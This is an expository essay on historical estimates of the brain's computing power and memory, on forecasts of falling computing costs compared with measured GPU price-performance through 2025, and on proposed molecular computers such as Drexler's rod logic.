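Moravec's suggestion that one large neuron might do the work of many small ones raises the same problem. In the peer commentary, he gave the example of a neuron with 10,000 synapses that matches 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. The 50 neurons have only 2,500 synapses in total, so each of those synapses would be doing four times as much as one on the large neuron. If synapses differ that much, no single number of operations per signal is right for the whole brain.

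### Merkle's energy method

Merkle also tried to put an upper limit on the brain's computing speed without counting synapses. He divided the power the brain consumes by the energy needed to move a nerve impulse one millimetre, which he chose as the basic operation.

Many axons have a fatty insulating layer called myelin, with gaps about a millimetre apart known as nodes of Ranvier. An impulse jumps from one gap to the next. The membrane of the axon stores electric charge, as a capacitor does, and each passing impulse discharges it, after which the cell has to charge it again. Merkle calculated the cost of one jump as follows:

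- **Voltage.** The inside of a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside. Sodium is more concentrated outside the cell, which adds the equivalent of another 50 millivolts to the force drawing sodium ions in. The total is 0.11 volts.
- **Capacitance of the gap.** A nerve membrane stores 1 microfarad per square centimetre. A small gap has a surface of 30 square micrometres, which gives 3 × 10^-13 farads.
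- **Capacitance of the insulated stretch.** This is 500 times as long as the gap, but myelin cuts the capacitance per unit of area by a factor of 250. It therefore adds twice as much as the gap, for a total of 9 × 10^-13 farads.
- **Energy.** A capacitor holds ½ × capacitance × voltage², which here is ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11², or about 5 × 10^-15 joules.

The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle rounded this down to 10, since much of the energy doesn't go into computing. At 5 × 10^-15 joules per one-millimetre step, 10 watts allows 2 × 10^15 steps a second. He considered this an upper bound because thicker fibres and fibres without myelin use more energy per step. He doubted that it was wrong by more than a factor of ten.

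To compare this with other estimates, Merkle had to convert millimetres into synapse operations, which required the average distance between synapses. He said neuroscience texts don't normally give this distance, so he estimated it from how fast people see. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays a signal by about a millisecond, so the signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time. He guessed that it travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That gives one synapse per millimetre, and so 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second.

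This conversion is the weakest part of the argument. The 100 synapses are a maximum, and if a signal passes only ten, the estimate falls to 2 × 10^14. A bigger problem is that Merkle followed a single path through the brain, while a real axon branches and one impulse sets off synapses on every branch. His spacing also can't be right as an average. At one synapse per millimetre, his own figure of 10^15 synapses would require a billion kilometres of axon. Even if that axon filled a 1.5-litre brain entirely, it could be only about 0.04 micrometres thick. But the gap in his energy calculation, 2 micrometres long with a surface of 30 square micrometres, implies a fibre nearly 5 micrometres thick.

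Synapses must therefore be much closer together on average, and an impulse that travels one millimetre must set off many of them. Synapses also use energy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that synaptic processes take 44 per cent of the cortex's energy and impulses only 16 per cent. Merkle's 2 × 10^15 is a reasonable limit on the total distance impulses can travel in a second, but it doesn't limit the number of synapse operations.

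Merkle noted that his energy result was only slightly below his synapse count and about a hundred times higher than his estimate from the retina. The closeness to the synapse count means little, because the energy result depends on the guessed spacing. He concluded that the brain's raw computing power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second, although his retina estimate had gone down to 10^12. Lennie later made better use of the brain's energy budget by working from the total energy used by a spike, which limits the firing rate directly and doesn't require Merkle's spacing.

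### Memory

A computer that matches the brain also has to store what the brain stores. The usual estimate gives each synapse one byte to record how strongly it affects the next neuron. Sandberg said experience with neural models supported this figure, and put the brain's capacity at about 10^14 bytes.

Bostrom argued that forecasters could ignore memory and concentrate on speed. He wrote that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Simulating a synapse that carries 100 signals a second takes at least 100 operations a second, so a computer fast enough to do it would have about 100 bytes of memory for that synapse, which needs only one. If Moravec was right that efficient programs could cut the speed requirement a thousandfold, memory would become the tighter limit, but only by about a factor of ten. Bostrom expected the same programs to cut the memory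 requirement at least tenfold.

His argument depends on the high firing rate. At 0.1 to 1 signal a second and one operation per signal, a computer just fast enough would have 0.1 to 1 byte per synapse, so memory would be at least as scarce as speed.

The ratio hasn't stayed constant either. The V100 graphics chip has only 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory for its 10^14 FLOP/s, or one byte for every 3,000 operations per second. By Carlsmith's figures, one to ten of these chips would supply 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, but storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 of them. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran into this problem when he simulated a brain. Storing every synapse's strength would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

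One byte per synapse may be too high. Carlsmith cites one study that found at least 4.7 bits per synapse and others that suggest one bit or less. But even at one bit each, 10^14 synapses would hold more than 10^13 bytes.

The brain might also use far less memory than its synapses could hold, a possibility Merkle explored in his 1988 article. The mathematician John von Neumann had estimated the brain's memory at 10^20 bits by counting every impulse in it over a lifetime, which Merkle thought was almost certainly too high. Merkle also distrusted estimates based on the number of synapses, because not all of them necessarily add to memory. He preferred a 1986 estimate by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, which was based on what people could recall.

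Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, the experimenters tested them with true/false and multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. They often gave the same test to people who had never seen the material, to measure how many answers people could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the two groups' scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying. People retained about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

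This is nearly a million times less than one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. Landauer estimated memory roughly as Moravec estimated speed, from what the brain achieves rather than from a count of its parts, and he too got a much lower number. But he measured only how much new material people added to what they already knew. Remembering a paragraph also depends on being able to see the letters and understand the language, and his figure leaves out the memory those abilities occupy, except for any part learned at the same two bits per second. Merkle pointed out that it also omits physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and the working memory people use while thinking. Landauer's result is good evidence that people retain few of the facts they meet, but much weaker evidence that a machine with human abilities could run in a few hundred megabytes.

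### Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. The forecasters of the 1990s wanted to know how much computing the brain does, whereas he looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can perform, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build one, but fewer might do.

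He used four methods:

- **The mechanistic method** adds up the cost of simulating the brain's signals, and it is the direct successor of the synapse counts. Carlsmith took 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- **The functional method** compares a part of the brain with a program that does the same job, as Moravec did with the retina.
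- **The limit method** divides the brain's power by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. It gives at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is over three million times Merkle's energy figure, because Merkle used what a nerve impulse really costs.
- **The communication method** compares how fast brains and computers move information around, and assumes that their computing speeds have a similar relation. One version suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less and another 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith hadn't checked either carefully and gave them little weight.

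Carlsmith trusted the mechanistic method most. One FLOP per arriving spike is enough to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The allowance of up to 100 covers complications. Sarpeshkar, for example, allowed 40 FLOPs for the way a signal's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith made a separate allowance for computing whether each neuron fires, from 100 FLOP/s per neuron for a very simple model to a million for a detailed one. For 10^11 neurons, this again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He judged that the brain's other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, wouldn't add much, because most are slower or less precise.

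The range could still be too low. Carlsmith counted computation only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. A 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues is relevant to Bostrom's worry about dendrites. They had to train a large artificial neural network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Using one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

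The estimate could also be too high, partly because of the redundancy that Bostrom pointed to. In one study of local networks with thousands of neurons, about ten variables were enough to describe most of the activity. Working from low-level parts can also overstate the computing needed, as it did with the V100's transistors. When programmers simulated every transistor of the 6502, a simple processor that normally runs at about a million cycles a second, a computer running at a billion cycles a second simulated only a thousand cycles a second. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the work, Carlsmith (2020) says that he found the arguments for lower figures more persuasive than those for higher ones. He adds that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that less would not be.

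Carlsmith's overall judgement was that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He also gave probabilities for a narrower case, a model with a separate unit for every neuron and synapse:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
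| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |

The estimates by Moravec, Merkle and Kurzweil are inside Carlsmith's main range, and Bostrom's is at the top of it. This supports the older totals more than the reasoning behind them. Carlsmith's firing rates are 10 to 2,000 times lower than those of Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil, which lowers his estimate, but he allowed up to 100 times as much computing for each signal, which raises it.

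### Reasons for the spread

The estimates from synapses and energy run from 10^13 to beyond 10^17, a range that combines three kinds of uncertainty. Two come from quantities that neuroscientists can in principle measure, the number of synapses and the firing rate. Each is uncertain by about a factor of ten, and forecasters in the 1990s got the firing rate wrong by more than that.

The third is how much detail a simulation has to include. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. According to Carlsmith, their figures range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that treats neurons in groups to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. To learn which level is enough, someone would have to build a simulation that behaves like the real brain and then find out what they can leave out, because measuring the brain more accurately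 won't settle the question. By 2020 nobody had managed this even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, although researchers had published a map of their connections in 1986.

The spread of the estimates is also a poor measure of how far off they might be. Carlsmith found nine estimates besides his own, including those by Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil, that multiply the number of synapses by firing rate. They range from 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because the writers chose different inputs. If their shared assumption of one operation per signal is badly wrong, all of them are wrong.

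Merkle didn't think errors of this size mattered much. When his estimate circulated in 1989, a reader, Thomas Donaldson, wrote that he might find reasons to think it was off by more than a factor of ten, but called this trivia and asked what such a number was good for. Merkle (1989), in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, answered that hardware would eventually outperform the brain by a huge margin. He argued that the basic delay is a millisecond in a nervous system and would be under a nanosecond in future computers, so a machine that copied the brain's methods could work a million times faster. A tenfold error makes little difference to that conclusion, but it matters more when predicting the year when a computer first matches a brain.

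## Extrapolating the price of computing

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster also needs a rate at which computing gets cheaper. Moravec and Kurzweil took their rates from charts that begin around 1900, and both expected the latest pace to continue or accelerate. It continued until the mid-2000s. Since then, computing power per dollar has grown roughly half as fast, though the exact figure depends heavily on what counts as an operation.

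### Moravec's price chart

Moravec calculated how many MIPS $1,000 would buy with each of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and plotted the results against the year. Students in a New York University course supplied the data for 1987 to 1994, as Moravec (1998) notes in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

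Mechanical calculators don't run instructions, so he needed a measure that covered them too. He defined computing power as the information a machine delivers per second. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the formula:

**computing power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]**

The formula divides the approximate amount of information that one operation handles by the average time an operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. It is useful because these few quantities are known for nearly every computer since 1940, but it ignores much of what modern computers do. Nordhaus used it to calculate that a Dell personal computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper. His own index, which relied on more elaborate tests for recent machines,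 gave 410 billion, so the formula still worked quite well for arithmetic.

On Moravec's chart, computing per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, which is about one doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He thought competition and better tools explained the speedup. Chip designers had replaced their drafting boards with cheap, powerful workstations, and the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers had fallen from two years to less than nine months.

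Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and estimated how fast the cost of computing fell in each decade. His rates correspond to these doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

This supports Moravec's figure of 12 months for the 1990s, but growth slowed for three decades and then jumped in about 1985, rather than gradually speeding up as he described.

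### Growth faster than exponential

Moravec's points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time itself was shrinking. A forecaster can extend such a curve in at least three ways. Over twenty years, the post-war doubling time of two years gives a thousandfold gain, and the latest doubling time of one year gives a millionfold gain. If the doubling time keeps shrinking and averages eight months, the gain is a billionfold. Choosing the wrong extrapolation can therefore make a forecast wrong by a factor of a million.

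Moravec based his forecast on the latest rate, though he saw signs of further acceleration in the chart. The latest rate comes from only a few years of data, in an unusually good period. Any estimate of acceleration depends on the shape of the whole curve, including the early part, where the data are worst.

Moravec found a thousandfold improvement over hand calculation by 1940, but Nordhaus found that the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and that the cost of a calculation had barely fallen in the decades before 1945. He warned that all estimates for the years before 1945 could contain large errors. In his data, the trend breaks in about 1944, when electronic computers arrived. If he is right, the curve bends upwards because of two separate bursts of progress, and forecasters have no steady acceleration to extrapolate.

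### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil first described the same history as a straight line. In a 1995 talk, published as *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil 2001), he said that computing per dollar had doubled every 18 months for more than a century. That can't be right, since it would mean 70 doublings between 1890 and 1995, a factor of 10^21.

By 2001 he had changed his mind about the shape. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 machines and reported a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he was writing. He fitted this formula to them:

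**calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)**

The formula gives growth by a factor of about 10^14 over the 20th century, or one doubling every two years on average. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. The formula predicts growth by a factor of about 20 million between 2000 and 2025.

Kurzweil explained the curve by the law of accelerating returns, which he applied to technology in general and to biological evolution. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so improvements in computers make further improvement faster. Success also attracts money, which speeds up improvement further. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. When one reaches its limits, another replaces it, and overall growth continues. He counted five technologies: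 electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be chips with circuits in three dimensions.

Kurzweil backed this up with a small mathematical model, which has three assumptions:

- Computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers.
- That knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing in use. With constant spending, these two assumptions produce ordinary exponential growth.
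- Spending on computing also grows exponentially. This makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, which he called double exponential growth.

(The solution he wrote down has the square of time in the exponent, which is a slower kind of acceleration. The formula he fitted to the machines is a true double exponential.)

The model depends mostly on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing yields the same amount of useful knowledge at every stage. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth is slower and may not accelerate at all. A good fit to the chart doesn't show that the assumption is true, since other models also produce curves that bend upwards.

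Critics of such extrapolations often point to species that multiply in a new habitat until they run out of food, like rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil answered that technology has no comparable limit in this century, because each stage supplies better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing new options. He also mentioned a more modest explanation from Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, who thought Moore's law might be just a set of industry expectations and goals. On that view, the pace might not continue if companies can no longer meet the goals or stop finding them worthwhile.

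There is only weak historical evidence that progress in computing does not slow when one technology replaces another. Kurzweil had only four such transitions to go on, and in Nordhaus's data the doubling time varied more than threefold from one decade to another. Kurzweil's chart also does not independently confirm Moravec's, because *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations* lists both *Mind Children* and Moravec's table of processors among its sources.

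### How long the trend would last

Bostrom was more cautious. He thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, which from 1997 meant 2012. This wasn't a prediction that growth would stop. Bostrom meant that after 2012 the past trend would no longer be a good reason to expect more growth, and that forecasters would have to look directly at what was physically possible. Even that would show only what people could build if they wanted to, not when they would build it. (He relied on Moore's law for longer than this himself, since his upper estimate of the brain needed growth until 2015 or 2024.)

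He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, though he listed several ways around it. He also thought progress could slow if the industry's spending, which had been rising for years, levelled off. A new chip took about 400 engineers to produce, a factory could cost over $2 billion, and the industry spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development.

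Many people in the semiconductor industry were more pessimistic. According to Moravec, major articles in 1996 warned that progress in electronics might end in about a decade. The cost of a factory was approaching a billion dollars. The smallest features on a chip were approaching 0.1 micrometres, and at much smaller sizes electrons would leak through barriers that should stop them. Chips were also getting hotter and their wires more crowded.

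Moravec had heard similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across and experienced engineers published lists of problems that included heat. Progress then sped up. He explained that research laboratories had had solutions for years, but engineers busy perfecting existing processes had hardly noticed them. He took the billion-dollar factories as a sign of a large and competitive market, since smaller plants could still make the same chips at a somewhat higher price. He expected existing methods to last another decade and new kinds of components, some already in laboratories, to take over after that.

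This is a reasonable argument against trusting the engineers' date, but it is weak evidence that growth would continue at the same rate. One failed warning shows that such problems can be solved, but some may not be. The 1996 articles turned out to be roughly right about heat and when it would matter.

### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock sets how many steps, or cycles, it takes per second. For decades, smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so manufacturers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when transistors kept shrinking but their power use stopped falling in proportion. In late 2005 Nordhaus priced an Intel Pentium 4 that ran at 3 billion cycles a second. Two decades later, the fastest desktop chips reach only about twice that speed.

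Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip instead. These help only if a programmer can divide the work into parts that run at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) take this much further. They calculate the colours of millions of pixels at once, so their designers had always cared more about total output than about the speed of any single task. Video games paid for most of their early development, as *Recent progress and challenges in exploiting graphics processors in computational fluid dynamics* (2013) describes, and by then the newest GPUs had more than ten times the peak speed of Intel's processors. Neural networks also consist mostly of calculations that can run at the same time. Bostrom had already written in 1997 that brain-like computation would suit large numbers of moderately fast processors.

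It is hard to say when improvement in price-performance slowed. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) describes a series that extends Moravec's data to 2014. In that series, MIPS per dollar doubled about every 14 months from 2000 to 2014, although growth seems to have fallen sharply in the last few years of the period. For roughly 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts found that the cheapest hardware was improving at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a doubling time of three to four years for 2008 to 2018.

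Figures for Intel's processors seem to contradict this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites research finding that their prices fell 42 per cent a year from 2004 to 2013, while performance rose 29 per cent a year. If these are separate gains, performance per dollar more than doubled every year. But economists' price indexes usually adjust for quality. If this one does, the 42 per cent already includes the better performance, and performance per dollar doubled about every 15 months. Either way, the slowdown probably came later, or was milder, for some products than for others.

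### Measured growth since 2006

The best long series now come from GPUs. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, covers 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and finds that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.1 years. The difference isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that it arose because laboratories had started to buy better chips.

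*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips from 2007 to 2025. Chip speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years, slightly faster than the old 18-month rule. But chip prices also doubled every five years, and the forecasts were about how much computing a fixed sum would buy. The table compares growth in computing per dollar in this data with the rates the forecasters used. The number of bits is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number.

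| Computing per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's rate for the late 1990s | 100% | 12 months | 260,000 times |
| Bostrom's slower rate | 59% | 18 months | 4,100 times |
| Measured, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years | 470 times |
| Measured, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years | 130 times |
| Measured, 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit units | 5% | 14 years | 2.4 times |

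At 16 bits, growth fell short of an 18-month doubling by a factor of about nine and of a 12-month doubling by a factor of about 550. At 32 bits, it fell short by factors of about 30 and 2,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes growth look a few percentage points slower than it was, but that difference is far too small to account for the shortfalls.

Prices have risen partly because manufacturers got more speed by making chips bigger. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) explains that larger chips are more likely to have defects, which raises the cost of each working chip. Power use has risen too, from 171 watts for Nvidia's best data-centre GPU in 2007 to 1,100 watts for its best in 2025.

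The newest figures are somewhat better. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* covers AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. After inflation, performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. That range includes 18 months but not 12. Growth was just 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one major change of product are not enough to show that the older pace has returned.

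Kurzweil's version of the forecast has done worst, because he expected acceleration. In his 2009 interview with the Computer History Museum, he said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days in the 1960s and would do so again in the next 25 years. That would require a doubling every ten months. At that pace, the gain by 2025 would have been more than 500,000-fold, but at the measured 16-bit rate it was about 240-fold. Silicon chips also remained the basis of computing. The move to GPUs changed how engineers arranged the transistors and brought a large gain, but growth afterwards was slower than in the 1990s.

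### Low-precision arithmetic

Scientific programs traditionally use 64 or 32 bits for each number, but neural networks usually work well with 16 and often with 8 or 4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add grids of numbers. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids in one step, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit circuits and tensor cores together made chips about ten times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic.

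Researchers disagree about whether to count the gain from tensor cores as ordinary progress. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports growth of 36 per cent a year in 16-bit speed and treats tensor cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues include them in the trend and get 62 per cent. Including them seems right for a buyer who wants to run neural networks, but it is riskier for forecasting, because a tenfold gain from a new kind of circuit may happen only once.

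The same goes for using numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which means doubling in just over a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this claim compares 16-bit speeds for older chips with 4-bit speeds for newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. A 4-bit number can be halved in length only twice before it is a single bit. Epoch AI's newer study largely avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, so two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation.

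Counting low-precision operations greatly changes the long-run comparison. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 of AI chips at the end of 2025 could do about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second. Moravec reported that personal computers costing a few thousand dollars did a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. If $1,000 bought 100 MIPS, or 10^8 operations a second, the gain is about 900,000 times in 28 years, or one doubling every 17 months. By this count, an 18-month extrapolation was almost exactly right. This growth is much faster than the trends within GPUs because it includes the rapid growth before 2006 and the one-off gains from switching to GPUs and then to tensor cores. But the comparison also treats a 1997 instruction and a 2025 tensor operation as equivalent.

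### Instructions and tensor operations

A MIPS rating describes a processor that can run any program, including one in which each step depends on the result of the last. A tensor operation is one small part of a large multiplication, and it is useful only if the program has thousands more to run at the same time. Deep Blue's chess chips had the same limitation, so Moravec gave the machine two ratings, one 3,000 times the other.

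Moravec had also met the problem in his own work when he tried to run a robot mapping program in 1992 on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors in a grid. He recalled in the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' peer commentary that he tried half a dozen arrangements, but the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop computer.

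Memory has also fallen behind speed, although Moravec and Bostrom both observed that it had always kept pace. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the amount of memory per dollar grew by only 9 per cent a year, and the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, per dollar, grew by under 8 per cent a year. Over 18 years, these grew about fivefold and fourfold, compared with 470-fold for 16-bit arithmetic. A program that has to fetch new data for every few calculations benefits little from the faster arithmetic.

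The prices are not comparable either. Moravec's $1,000 bought a complete computer, while the recent studies price only the chip and the board it comes on. In 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 cost of a Dell computer that Nordhaus examined. The recent figures also use manufacturers' advertised peak speeds, and real programs usually run more slowly. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is probably less than an outside customer would pay.

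The 17-month figure therefore seems too generous as a measure of general computing, but it may be the right one for neural networks, whose computation consists mostly of these multiplications. In 2001, Kurzweil similarly based his projections from 2000 onwards on special circuits for neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than an ordinary Pentium. Moravec's brain estimate is harder to compare with tensor operations, because he based it on the instructions a general-purpose computer needs to detect edges and motion. A chip that does 10^14 tensor operations a second matches his figure of 100 million MIPS only if the programs he had in mind can do nearly all their work by multiplying grids of numbers.

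## Molecular, reversible and quantum computing in the forecasts

Moravec and Kurzweil extended their price curves past the point where many engineers expected silicon chips to stop improving, so they had to say what might come next. Their candidates included single-electron switches, carbon nanotube circuits and three-dimensional chips. Merkle looked much further ahead, to computers with molecular parts, and argued that one such machine could have the abilities of a billion people or more. These claims need very different evidence, because human-equivalent hardware in the 2020s only requires prices to keep falling for another two or three decades, while machines a billion times faster than a brain depend on what physics allows and whether anyone can build them.

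### Successors to the silicon chip

Moravec's main candidates in 1998 were single-electron transistors and quantum dots. An ordinary transistor controls a smooth flow of many electrons. The new devices use the wave behaviour of electrons at very small scales, switching when the waves reinforce or cancel each other. Moravec pointed out that, unlike ordinary transistors, they work better as they shrink. At 1998 sizes, the wave pattern was so fine that a little heat scrambled it, so researchers had demonstrated the devices mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero. Smaller devices have coarser patterns, which take more heat to disrupt. He expected them to work at room temperature at a size of about 0.01 micrometres, with over a thousand times the density of existing circuits and possibly a thousand times the speed.

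Together those gains would multiply computing power by a million, the whole gap between a 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 and the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated for the brain. But his forecast depended on a much smaller gain. He expected existing methods to last another decade and to produce chips of over 100,000 MIPS in that time, a thousandth of his brain estimate. That left about ten doublings between 2008 and 2030, so even the old pace of one every two years would have been enough, provided such chips were cheap enough for a home computer.

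He also described quantum computers and switches made of single molecules, which might fit a billion times more circuitry into a given volume. He expected both to matter eventually, but wrote that "humanlike robots are likely to arrive without their help". Their slow development therefore doesn't count against his predicted date.

Kurzweil relied more heavily on a change of technology. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he argued that chips are flat while the brain computes in three dimensions. He said the brain's signalling is ten million times slower than electronics, but that it compensates by using a hundred trillion connections at once. He expected computers to be massively parallel in fifteen or twenty years. In his 2005 book he favoured circuits made from carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide. Stacking circuits fits more of them into a given space, but it doesn't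 automatically make them cheaper, because a manufacturer still has to make every layer and heat from the inner layers has to escape through the outer ones.

Bostrom mostly listed refinements of existing methods, including drawing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light or X-rays, adding layers, using bigger silicon wafers and switching to materials such as gallium arsenide. He mentioned that quantum transistors were under development, but covered molecular nanotechnology and quantum computing only in a one-line note about the longer term.

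### Drexler's rod logic

The best-known design for a molecular computer came from Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of building machines by positioning individual molecules. He developed the design in his MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). It computes with sliding rods about a nanometre wide instead of electronics.

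Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, explains how Drexler's rod logic works. Two rods with knobs on them cross at right angles. Depending on the first rod's position, its knob either blocks the second rod or lets it slide. Each rod's position represents 0 or 1, so whether the second rod can move depends on the first rod's value. Drexler used this mechanism to design a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Any logical function can be built from NAND gates.

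Drexler's example computer has these specifications:

- **Size.** It has a million gates and 10,000 registers, which are small memory cells, in a cube 400 nanometres on a side.
- **Speed.** It performs about 10^9 operations a second, ten times as many as a typical desktop computer of 1998.
- **Power.** It uses about 60 nanowatts, or 60 billionths of a watt.

By these figures, 100,000 such computers would reach Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 ops. Packed together, they would form a speck about 19 micrometres across and use 6 milliwatts. Larger blocks would be very hard to cool, because a solid litre would give off about a billion watts, comparable to the output of a large power station.

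Freitas thought that mechanical computers would almost certainly be slower than electronic ones of similar size. A rod has to move whole atoms, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons, and signals travel along it at the speed of sound. He put the switching time at about 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and thought electronic devices might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. But engineers can model rods more easily, so rod logic could serve as a cautious estimate of what molecular computers might achieve, since better designs would presumably do more.

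That argument works only if the parts behave as calculated and someone can make them. Nobody had built the design when Freitas was writing. Almost twenty years later, *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) proposed a mechanically simpler scheme, but they hadn't built a working system either.

### The minimum energy of erasing a bit

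Computers can get smaller and faster only if they don't overheat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM (not Thomas Landauer, who measured human memory), proved that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases.

Drexler's register shows where this minimum comes from. It is a tiny box with a barrier across the middle and a ball on one side or the other, which stands for 0 or 1. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, so that the ball wanders through the whole box, and then a rod pushes the ball into the side for 0. Heat keeps the ball moving, so it presses on the rod like a gas with a single molecule. Its pressure is kT divided by the volume of the box, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. Squeezing such a gas into half its volume takes this much work:

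**minimum energy to erase one bit = kT × ln 2**

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the result is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, all of which becomes heat.

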